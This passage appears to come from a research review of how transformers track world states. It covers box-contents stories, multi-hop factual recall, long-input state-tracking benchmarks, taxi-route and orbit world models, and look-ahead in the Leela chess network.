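To test H1, the researchers trained linear probes to predict each object's box from the activations at "the", the last word of the question. They trained a second set of probes to predict only whether each object was in the box the question asked about. A story mentions few of the 100 possible objects, so a probe could score well by always predicting "absent". The researchers therefore scored the probes only on objects that the story had mentioned.

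In CodeLlama, the probes for all seven boxes stayed below 30% accuracy at every layer, against about 12% for guessing. The probes for the box in question reached nearly 90%, against 50% for guessing. A third set of probes reliably identified the objects mentioned in the story, so the activations contained that information but did not organise it by box.

The model seems to put a box's contents together only at the very end of the text, as H2 predicts. Probes at the box number in each event, where the model could have kept an earlier record, found only 29% of the objects that were in the box at that point, and only 13% of the objects they reported were really there. At the box number in the question, the figures were 36% and 9%. Two words later, at "the", they rose to 63% and 57%.

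For the second pair, the researchers trained probes to read what the box had contained before the last event that affected it, before the last two, and so on. Under H3, older contents should be easiest to read in shallower layers. Neither model showed this order. The probes could read older contents to some extent, but H4 predicts this too, because one event changes only part of what a box holds.

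The models were often wrong on this task when the prompt contained only the story. CodeLlama named the exact contents of a non-empty box 13% of the time after one event affecting that box, and 2% of the time after seven. Llama-3.1-70B was right 29% of the time after one such event, but 91% of the time when the prompt also included two solved examples. The comparison of H3 and H4 used only stories that the model had answered correctly, so those results at least describe successful answers. But the probes ran without solved examples, and a model may use a different method when given them.

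### Looking back for an object

If the model keeps no record, it must find the right objects at the end. Tang and colleagues traced how it does this with path patching, a form of activation patching that follows the effect of one component on another. They found four groups of attention heads that pass information along a chain. For example, if the opening list puts the peach in Box 1, the model has to complete "Box 1 contains the" with "peach".

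1. In early layers, heads at the "1" in the opening list read the phrase around it and record the peach's place in the order of objects.
2. In middle layers, heads at the "1" in the question attend to the earlier "1" and copy that place.
3. Other heads in the middle layers, at "the", copy it from the "1" in the question.
4. In later layers, heads at "the" attend to the object in that place and make "peach" more probable.

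Earlier researchers had found this look-back circuit in stories where nothing changes. The model uses a similar circuit for an event such as "Put the watch into Box 1", with many of the same heads in the last two steps and mostly different ones in the first two. The four steps happen one after another, but a longer story doesn't need more steps, because the model can look up the peach and the watch at the same time.

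Copying activations between two stories shows that the third step passes on an object's position in the order, not the object itself. In the first story, the opening list has the apple in Box 1 and then the jade in Box 2. Someone then puts a map in Box 3 and a photo in Box 1, so Box 1 contains the apple and the photo. In the second story, Box 1 contains an orange, which was second in the opening list, and a pear, which was the first object put in. The researchers copied the middle-layer activations at "the" from the second story into the first. The model then answered with the jade and the map, which have the same positions in the first story as the orange and the pear have in the second. Neither the jade nor the map is in Box 1 or appears in the second story.

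### A tag for removed objects

Removal is harder to study because a correct answer leaves out the removed object. Tang and colleagues first measured how a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" changes the score the model gives to each object as the next word. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the story. The removed object's score rose least, so it fell relative to the others, even when the question was about a different box. This suggested that the model was suppressing the jar everywhere, not just in Box 2.

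The researchers then looked for a signal that marks the jar as removed. For every pair of object and box, they trained a probe to classify the object as never in the box, currently in it, or removed from it. The probes could decode this status at two positions in the removal sentence, the object's name and the box number. To find out which position the model uses, the researchers erased the directions the probes relied on, one layer at a time.

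Erasing the remove tags at a removed object's name in early layers often made the model list the object again, while erasing them at the box number did not. The model relies on the tag at the object's name, even though the box number would be a better source because it specifies which box the object is missing from. Moving an object works in much the same way. The object's name gets a remove tag, and the destination box gets a signal that the object is there.

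How the tag at the object's name lowers the object's score at the end of the question is still unclear, because attempts to trace a circuit failed. The tag is also only part of the mechanism. In most of the models tested, an object's score fell further behind when the question was about the box it had left, so some information about the box also affects the score.

### When the tag gives the wrong answer

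Suppressing an object everywhere worked in the original stories because no two objects had the same name. It can fail when names repeat. Suppose Box 0 contains a pill, and Box 3 contains a jar and another pill. Someone removes the pill from Box 0, and the question is what Box 3 contains. The look-back circuit correctly finds the jar and the pill in Box 3. But the remove tag on "pill" in the removal sentence isn't tied to Box 0, so the model suppresses "pill" and answers only "jar".

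Tang and colleagues predicted this failure and two others from the mechanism. In one, the story includes an instruction to remove a hat from Box 0 although the hat is in Box 3, so nothing should change. In the other, someone removes a peach and then puts it into another box. The researchers wrote 300 stories of each kind and counted how often the model left out the object. For the failures, they then erased the tag at a single layer and checked whether the model included the object.

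| Story | Object wrongly left out, 13B | Object wrongly left out, 70B | Repaired by erasing the tag, 13B | Repaired by erasing the tag, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box without the object | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Same object in two boxes | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Object removed, then put back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The repair rates are for whichever layer worked best. The first two rows support the account well, because the tag that predicted the errors also removed most of them. An instruction to remove a hat from the wrong box is odd, and a reader might assume the narrator meant Box 3, but the pill story isn't ambiguous in this way.

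The third row fits less well. The smaller model fails as predicted, but erasing the tag repairs only a quarter of the failures. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to work out which event came last, and erasing a tag can't do that. Llama-3.1-70B left out the returned object in only about three of the 300 stories, so its 50% repair rate means little. The larger model must have some way to let a later event override an earlier removal, and a tag without order or place doesn't explain how.

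These models therefore combine query-time retrieval with a heuristic rule for removal, which is correct only if every name is unique.

### From Dallas to Austin

For some questions, the text doesn't contain everything a model needs. The answer to the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" is Austin, but the prompt never mentions Texas, which links Dallas to Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and Texas is the bridge.

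Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes this prompt. They trained a substitute for its MLPs made of 30 million units called features, many of which each respond to a single recognisable concept. Tracing the connections between features suggested that "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

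They then tested this on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model output other state capitals instead. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged. In the strongest test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland. The model output "Sacramento", although the prompt still said "Dallas". A network that only associated "Dallas" with "Austin" should not change its output this way when the state features are swapped.

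The tracing also found a more direct path to the answer alongside the two-step route. It is unclear how common such clean cases are. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are successes.

### When the first answer comes too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the same sequence in six open models, using a large set of questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They tried to exclude questions that a model could answer by association. For example, they dropped this question if a model still output "Yoko Ono" after they removed either the song title or the word "performer".

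Patchscopes, the method used to read the activations, copies a vector from the model into a second prompt that asks for a short description of something. The model's answer shows what the vector encodes. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge (here, John Lennon) first became readable around layer 8 on average, at the word "Imagine". The final answer became readable around layer 17, at the end of the question. In all six models, the bridge became readable before the answer on average, but Patchscopes found the bridge in only 46% to 75% of the questions the models answered correctly.

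This order suggests why a model may store both facts and still answer the question wrong. The model can look up John Lennon's wife, Yoko Ono, only in layers after the one where it identified him. If the fact about his marriage is stored in earlier layers, the model has already passed them. To test this, Biran and colleagues took a vector from a deep layer, put it back into a shallower layer at the same position and let the model continue. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one such move produced the right answer.

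The 66% figure is generous because it takes the best pair of layers for each question, and some of the many attempts could succeed by luck. The timing evidence is also mixed. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later in questions answered incorrectly than in those answered correctly, but slightly earlier in the other two. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou divide the recall of a single fact into four stages and instead trace many two-hop failures to the last one, in which the model extracts the attribute specified by the relation.

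Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested the explanation by controlling what a network learned. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts, each linking two made-up entities, and on questions that chained some of those facts. The network answered new questions perfectly if both facts had appeared in chains during training. If only the second fact had appeared in chains, accuracy improved later and only partly. If the second fact had appeared only by itself, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the network could recall both facts separately.

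The bridge was present even in the chains that failed, so the problem was in the second step. When a question needs only one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers pass it on. In a chain, the lower layers look up the first fact and the upper layers have to look up the second. The upper layers never learn to do this for facts that appear in training only outside chains. Zhang and colleagues then made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that the network could use the same lookup twice. This version could also answer the chains that had failed before.

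Pretrained models have a similar weakness. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models that learned invented facts in additional training. They recalled each fact perfectly but combined two of them no better than chance unless they wrote out the intermediate step. They could succeed without writing it out when one fact was invented and the other was real.

Models' success also depends on the kind of bridge. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* excludes questions whose first and last items may have appeared together in training. The best models could combine 80% of the remaining pairs of facts when the bridge was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. Chains through countries may be common enough in ordinary text for deep layers to learn facts about countries as well, but nobody has shown that this explains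 the difference.

### Longer chains

If each fact needs its own lookup in a deeper layer, longer chains should require deeper networks. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports training networks on chains of two, three and four facts. The number of layers needed grew in proportion to chain length, and the amount of training data needed grew exponentially. If the networks combined facts in parallel, each added fact would require fewer extra layers as chains got longer, but three lengths are too few to rule this out by themselves.

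However, a pretrained model may not follow the chain in order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. On two-hop questions, the bridge became readable before the answer, as in the earlier work. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, at the end of the question. The first bridge became readable later, at layer 5.6, at the last word of the name the question starts from. A strict sequence of lookups could not produce the answer before the first bridge.

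Liu and colleagues think that the shallow layers recall many likely answers at once from the wording of the question, and that attention in deeper layers picks one. For example, a question about the language spoken in some country narrows the answer to a few dozen words before the model identifies the country. To test whether this early guess matters, they corrupted the shallow activations at the end of the question. This considerably reduced the probability of the right answer in GPT-J. In Llama 3, the stronger model, it had much less effect than corrupting the activations at the name the question starts from. An answer that is readable early can therefore contribute little to the final prediction, and the model may still rely mostly on the serial route.

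Newer models are better at such questions. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models that had to answer without writing any reasoning first. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. Earlier models were therefore far from the limit of what one forward pass can do, though the scores don't show how the models reach their answers.

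### Why one task takes steps and the other does not

In a box story, the question supplies the box number and every event names both its box and its object, so the model can look up all the relevant events at once. The question about Dallas requires two lookups in order, because the model can't look up the capital until it has found Texas.

The chains are also short. A network with 32 or 80 layers can easily fit two or three lookups, but a story can contain more events than the network has layers to spare. And the facts in a chain don't change, so a model that looks them up one after another isn't updating a world state. It is closer to the small network that climbed a tree one connection at a time.

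The permutation networks, which composed events in parallel, fit this explanation too. An instruction such as "the object in first place goes to second" doesn't name the object, so a network can't track it by looking for mentions of it. Tang and colleagues suspect that their results differ from those on permutations because naming the objects in every event may remove the need to represent the states in between.

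If that is right, a small change to the box stories should make the model use a different mechanism. Suppose a story says "Move everything in Box 1 to Box 2" and then "Move everything in Box 2 to Box 3". A model that only searches for sentences mentioning Box 3 will not find the peach that started in Box 1. To find it, the model has to apply the moves in order or combine them. Probes for the boxes' intermediate contents, which failed on the original stories, might then succeed.

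### Writing every state down

A model can also carry the state forward in the text it writes. Code world models, which are language models trained on records of running Python code, do this for programs. In these records, each executed line is followed by the current values of the variables. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) tested one such model on programs that repeatedly rearrange the values of five variables, which is the same problem as tracking five permuted objects.

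The model did well on short programs, but its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 rearrangements. The model has to copy each line of the program before it writes the new values, and the usual cause of failure was that it wrote a line that wasn't in the program, rather than that it computed an update incorrectly. In a smaller example with three variables, a, b and c were 6, 8 and 6. The next line should have swapped the first two values, giving 8, 6 and 6. The model instead wrote a line that moved the last value to the front, and correctly computed 6, 6 and 8 for it. Every later state was also correct for the program as the model had written it, including the wrong line.

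Rahmani then supplied the correct line at every step and let the model write only the values. Accuracy was 90% after 128 steps, the longest test. If errors are independent, that is about one wrong update in 1,200. Rahmani concludes that such models can carry a state forward for hundreds of steps. This is plausible but goes beyond the test, and at the same error rate accuracy would fall to about 78% after 300 steps.

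This is the clearest case of stepping in a language model, though the steps are written in the text. The network computes each new state from the last one it wrote and the latest line. So a transformer can learn an accurate transition rule even if it doesn't apply that rule repeatedly within a forward pass. The model is weakest at finding its place in the program, which is a retrieval problem.

When programs applied five functions in a row, the model was always right for numbers, lists and several other kinds of data, but only 25% of the time for strings of text. Rahmani attributes the errors on strings to how text is split into tokens. The characters "-." form one token on their own but are split differently inside "a-.-.b", so the model may fail to recognise them when it reads back a state it has written down.

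### The cost of going step by step

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of tests that includes several state-tracking tasks with very long inputs. One task has 100 tables, each with three balls under five cups. The input lists thousands of swaps, and the model must say where the balls on one table ended up. The researchers told the models not to use code to solve the tasks, because a short program could solve them easily.

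Models that write out their reasoning had about 16,000 extra tokens for it, and many went through the operations one by one until they ran out of tokens. One Qwen 3.5 model had reached swap 817 when its reasoning broke off without an answer. Only about one swap in a hundred concerns any particular table, so a better strategy would be to pick out the relevant swaps first and step through only those.

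Some reasoning models did worse than the versions without reasoning training, which answer directly. Raising the token limit didn't help much. When Yen and colleagues raised it from 8,000 to 16,000, scores sometimes rose, but they levelled off between 16,000 and 32,000. With 128,000 tokens of input, even the highest limit leaves room to restate only about a quarter of the events, so the test doesn't show how well the models would do if they could finish.

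Even strong commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, had trouble with the longest inputs, which were 512,000 tokens. On the tasks with cups, piles of coins and stock-market orders, they often did no better than simple guesses, such as assuming every pile was unchanged. They were nearly perfect at finding single facts in inputs of the same length.

Two variations hint at what models do when they don't write out every step. In the original coin task, most events added or removed one coin, and the rest swapped two piles. When most events were swaps instead, some models' scores fell by up to half on shorter inputs. Additions and removals can be summed in any order, which attention does easily, but swaps change which pile each later event affects.

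Yen and colleagues listed the orders in the market task from last to first. A model that updates a state as it reads should do much worse on this version, because each order arrives before the ones it depends on. Yet most models' scores changed by less than three percentage points. They take this as a sign that models don't necessarily process the events in sequence. The result fits the retrieval seen in the box stories, but a model that couldn't track the market at all would also score about the same in either order.

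## Street maps and planetary orbits: accurate prediction without a consistent world

If a network's predictions depend on a single world state, it shouldn't matter which events led to that state. For example, two different routes to the same street corner should leave a network with the same predictions about where a taxi can go next. Researchers can check this from the network's outputs alone. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into two tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Networks trained on street directions often failed these tests, although almost every turn they predicted was legal.

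### Two tests on a small grid

The tests build on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from automata theory. In an automaton without redundant states, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. For example, a street grid might have corners A, B, C and D in a row from west to east, with E, F, G and H directly north of them. Two-way streets connect neighbouring corners.

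A taxi starts at corner A. The routes "north, east" and "east, north" both lead to corner F, so the same continuations are possible after both. If a network accepts "east, east" after the first route and rejects it after the second, it is treating one corner as two. Vafa and colleagues call this a compression error.

A taxi can go north, east or west from either corner B or corner C. The difference between the corners shows only after two moves, because "east, east" is possible from B but not from C. A network that treats B and C as the same place makes a distinction error, which a test of its next move alone would miss.

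A model can do well on such a test without tracking the state at all. In one of the study's examples, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, until all the columns are full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

The network counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. The compression score is the average share of cases in which the network accepts the same continuations after two routes to the same corner with the same destination. Routes to different corners are scored on recall and precision. Recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the network also treats as distinguishing, and precision is the share of those it treats as distinguishing that really are.

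### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The start and end points came from real taxi rides, but the researchers computed the routes on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contained the start, the destination and a list of compass directions. The researchers trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and a third on random walks.

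On new pairs of start and destination, 96% to 99% of the networks' complete routes were valid. The first network found the shortest route 97% of the time. The researchers then forced detours. At each move, there was a set probability that they would replace the network's turn with the legal turn it had ranked lowest.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
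|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 66% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 64% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 51% |

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by 6,400 routes from the network trained on random walks. Their program used real streets wherever it could, but still had to add streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over others. When the researchers added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors by a network with a good map would not explain the added streets.

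On Othello, the network trained on random games did well on both tests, but the one trained on championship games did poorly.

### A map behind the bad routes

*World Modeling in Transformers* reports that the random-walk network does contain an accurate street map. The researchers could identify 99.6% of intersections at least 90% of the time from the activations at layer 18 of 48. They also edited the represented position of a taxi that was one move from its goal. The network then chose the move that would reach the goal from the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% for edits using random intersections.

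The network also seems to compute the taxi's current position from its earlier positions. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, erasing the position information at all earlier moves cut the accuracy of reading the current intersection from 99.8% to 14.8%. Accuracy was 60% when only the most recent earlier position was kept, and 92% when the last six were kept. Erasing the information about which moves the taxi had made had little effect.

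In another test, the researchers inserted an intersection into the activations and then supplied a move. For 77% of streets, the signal for the correct next intersection grew more than the signal for any other intersection. This is close to the test for stepping that the Othello studies lacked.

However, the network can't be making one update per layer, because rides can last up to 99 moves and the current position is already readable at layer 18. It may instead combine several recent, partly finished estimates, much as Maar proposed for Othello-GPT.

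The illegal turns mostly happen because the network loses track of its position on this map. In the routes used to draw the map, the start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. When a ride had already taken many moves and the destination was still far away, the signal for the current position weakened, and signals for other intersections led to illegal turns. These situations accounted for 5% of the positions visited and 57% of the illegal moves. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

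A network can fail the compression test even when it represents the current intersection correctly. In all 146 pairs of routes that the researchers examined, the network represented the same, correct intersection at the end of both routes, but 94 pairs still failed because the network made errors later, during the continuations. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) avoids a related problem by keeping the distance between start and destination within the range seen in training, so that poor long-range planning is not mistaken for an incoherent map.

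These replies undermine the claim that the random-walk network has no coherent map, although its routes remain unreliable. The claim still seems about right for the networks trained on shortest routes, in which the researchers could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections.

### Looking up the last relevant event

A different setup can produce a world model exact enough for planning. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) trained transformers on lists of actions labelled as possible or impossible. Each action requires certain facts to be true and makes others true or false. For example, walking through a door requires the door to be open, and whether it is open depends only on the last action that opened or closed it.

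Some of their networks used "stick-breaking" attention, which favours the most recent match. If s(i, j) between 0 and 1 measures how well action j matches what action i is looking for, the weight on j is

w(i, j) = s(i, j) × (1 − s(i, j+1)) × … × (1 − s(i, i−1)).

A strong match at any later position therefore cancels the earlier ones. Standard transformers worked well on long lists with this attention, but not without it. The researchers also extracted explicit rules from trained networks, and ordinary planning programs used these rules to solve new problems. Such a network can be exact without stepping through the states, because for each fact it only has to find the last event that changed that fact. These networks also had an advantage over the taxi networks, which never saw examples of impossible routes.

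### From positions to forces

A year after the taxi study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked a similar question about physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as a list of positions at regular intervals. Its predictions on new systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999).

Kepler could also predict planets' positions accurately by describing their orbits as ellipses. Newton's laws explained the ellipses and applied to many other problems. To test whether the network had learned anything like Newton's laws, the researchers trained it on a little new data and examined what it learned. They call this method an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, this method changes the network's weights.

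A walker on a line of five places shows how this works. The walker starts at place 1, so "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to place 2. The researchers assign 0 or 1 to each place at random, fine-tune the network on 100 examples and look at its answers for other histories. They repeat this with many random assignments. If φ(x) is the state after history x, and m(x) is the fine-tuned network's answer, the two measures are

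R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)),

D-IB = P(m(x) ≠ m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

The first measures whether the network treats histories with the same state alike, and the second measures whether it separates histories with different states. The transformer and an LSTM had both predicted legal moves perfectly. With scores rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68 on the two measures, and the LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92.

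For orbits, the state is the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers used 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of this state, and compared the network with a model that received the state directly. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

They then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, which by Newton's law is

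F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. With 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as training data, its predictions for the rest were poor. After further fine-tuning on thousands of other systems, the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples, including

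F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

A simple method that received the true state led to Newton's law every time.

This comparison favours the simple method because a light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, and the network received only positions. The researchers partly made up for this by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. A network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses did no better.

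### What fine-tuning reveals

Fine-tuning a network to test what it knows may destroy that knowledge. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) instead used linear probes, which left the network's weights unchanged. The probes recovered the inverse-square relation on systems outside the training range with a correlation above 0.90, while methods that adapted the network could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. In a repeat of the orbit experiment, fine-tuning made the network discard speed and distance, which change along an orbit, and rely on the constant mass.

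Both results could be right, since a network can contain a quantity that fine-tuning doesn't readily use. If so, an inductive bias probe is a better guide to how the network will adapt than to how it makes its original predictions. A linear probe can find such a quantity, but it doesn't test whether the network uses it.

The Othello results in the same study show why the scores need careful reading. Pretraining on Othello moves did not improve the transformer's scores on the inductive bias probe, and its D-IB was lower than that of an untrained copy (0.62 against 0.84). Yet what it had learned about the game clearly helped when the researchers fine-tuned both networks to predict whether black or white had more discs. The pretrained network was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained one.

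### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks grouped boards by their legal moves. When they fine-tuned networks to output the full board, the predicted board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves. The inductive bias scores fit this explanation, as the transformer's D-IB was 0.63 for different boards with different legal moves and 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves. The other four network designs showed the same pattern.

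The difference between such boards can matter later, as with corners B and C, even for a network that predicts only the next move. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues proved that a network whose next-move predictions are right after every possible history must have the whole world model right. But this theorem is about outputs. A transformer can look back at the full list of moves, so it doesn't have to separate B from C internally until the difference affects a prediction.

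Grouping intersections by legal moves also doesn't rule out a detailed map. In the random-walk taxi network, 91% of intersections had representations closest to the average for intersections with the same legal moves, although the network could tell nearly all of them apart. *World Modeling in Transformers* suggests that this grouping limits the damage from errors, because if the network confuses two intersections that allow the same turns, its next move is still legal.

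### Ellipses or forces

An ellipse exactly describes a single planet's orbit, so failing to find forces doesn't show that a network relies on unsound rules. Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, compares this to people who can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations. Liu argues that many world models can fit a single prediction task equally well, and that more varied tasks would narrow the choice.

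Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the ellipses directly. They first noticed a problem with the orbit network's input. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with an unrelated random vector for each one, so it had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these vectors only roughly (R² of 0.86).

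They trained their own networks on continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions, which made the networks better at recovering from their own errors. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, probes decoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, probes decoded the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of 0.999 for the force.

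These are two ways of computing the next position. A network can use the whole history to work out the ellipse and then continue the curve, or it can step forward from the last two positions. For a short time step Δt, the second method is roughly

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²,

where r is now the planet's position relative to the sun and a is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. Rearranging gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions. A network that holds the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next therefore contains the force almost automatically, which makes the probe result less impressive than it looks. Liu and colleagues did not edit the activations to test whether the network used the force. The networks with longer histories also predicted more accurately, so ordinary training would tend to favour the ellipse.

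Training a network to estimate physical quantities can improve its forecasts. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins and next-token prediction but also trained the network to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This improved long forecasts, although the network didn't use the extra output when generating them. However, better estimates of physical quantities did not always lead to better forecasts.

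### Which method for a spring?

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, asked which numerical method a transformer uses for a weight bouncing on a spring. Without friction, its position x and velocity v after k time steps follow directly from their starting values:

xₖ = x₀ cos(kωΔt) + (v₀/ω) sin(kωΔt),

where ω sets the speed of the oscillation. The same result comes from repeating an exact one-step update, known as the matrix exponential:

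xₙ₊₁ = xₙ cos(ωΔt) + (vₙ/ω) sin(ωΔt),

vₙ₊₁ = vₙ cos(ωΔt) − ωxₙ sin(ωΔt).

Kantamneni and colleagues thought it unlikely that a transformer would use the direct formula and did not test it. They compared the exact update with two approximations, a Taylor expansion and a method that combines several earlier steps. Approximations work well only for short steps. For example, if ω = 1, x = 1 and v = 0, the exact position after a quarter of an oscillation is 0, but a third-order Taylor expansion gives −0.23.

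The researchers trained 25 small networks on lists of positions and velocities, then looked in the networks' activations for the coefficients each method would need. The exact update's coefficients were the easiest to read and explained up to 78% of the variation in a network's activations, compared with 53% and 42% for the two approximations. The researchers then replaced activations with ones reconstructed from these coefficients alone. With the exact update, 18 networks still predicted better than guessing, compared with 11 for either approximation. When the researchers changed the time step in the reconstruction, the predictions changed to match.

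So these networks probably apply an exact transition rule, but only once per forward pass. The input already contains the latest position and velocity, so the network only has to infer the coefficients from earlier steps and make one update. The evidence was much weaker for a spring with friction, where the coefficients of the exact update explained at most 16% of the variation.

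## Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban networks

A network that follows a game from its move list has to work out how past moves changed the board. Choosing a good move is a different problem, because a move's value depends on future positions. A network might manage with rules about the present position, such as a preference for captures, or it might compute something about future moves. Researchers have found detailed evidence of the latter in two game-playing networks.

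Both networks play games rather than predict text. The first is the policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero. It takes the whole board as input, unlike the networks trained on chess or Othello move lists, and assigns a probability to each legal move. The second is a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

A network can look ahead along a single line of play, but to search, it must also produce several lines, evaluate where they lead and choose among them.

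### A chess network trained on the results of search

The full Leela program combines its network with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out moves and replies and explores the promising ones most. For each training position, the network learned to predict the share of the search's visits that went to each move. A single forward pass therefore has to approximate a calculation that examined many future positions. Look-ahead would help with this, but a large collection of rules about the present board might do almost as well.

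The most studied version is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has one token position for each of the 64 squares, and each position can attend to every other. The network scores each move from two vectors, one at the square where the piece starts and one at its target square. It plays well even without search. A slightly smaller version reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, far above most amateurs.

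In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for positions that simple rules would probably get wrong. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave at least 50% probability to every move the solver had to find, and a much weaker network gave each of those moves at most 10%. The weaker network also had to find the opponent's reply, so that the line was close to forced. This left about 22,500 puzzles. Each player's turn counts as one move here, so the solver makes the first and third moves.

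### One puzzle through the layers

In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about the rook move should affect the probability it assigns to the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They made a second board with a small change on h6. With this change, Leela no longer favoured the knight move, but the weaker network's output hardly changed. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activations at one square with those from the altered board. The patching described for the box stories did the reverse, using clean activations to restore a correct answer. In the chess experiment, a large effect means that the network's output depended on the overwritten information.

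In an early layer, patching h6 had the largest effect, as expected, because the two inputs differ only there. In the middle layers, patching h4 had the largest effect, although the rook would not reach that square for two more moves. In the late layers, the largest effect came from patching g6, the square from which the network reads the score of the knight move.

The same pattern appeared in the averages over all puzzles. The researchers measured the effect in log odds, which for a probability p are

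ln(p / (1 − p)).

In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the first move's target and the altered square leaves 61 squares in each puzzle. The strongest effect among them averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

The information at h4 still has to reach g6 before it can affect the output. One route runs through head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12). In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 attention weights was the one carrying information from the third move's target to the first move's target. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. The weight mattered less in the remaining puzzles,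 so the network must have other routes.

Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the future move. Of the network's 360 heads, 78 attend mostly along the moves of one kind of piece (knight, bishop or rook). In the example, a rook head could carry information from h4 to the squares that a rook there would attack. To test this, Jenner and colleagues took puzzles with solutions longer than three moves and identified the heads for the piece that makes the third move. They blocked those heads from carrying information out of the move's target square, except back to the piece's starting square, so that the network could still represent the move itself. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

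The researchers also trained a probe to find the third move's target. If h_g is the vector at the first move's target and h_y the vector at some other square y, the probe gives that square the score

(U h_y) · (V h_g),

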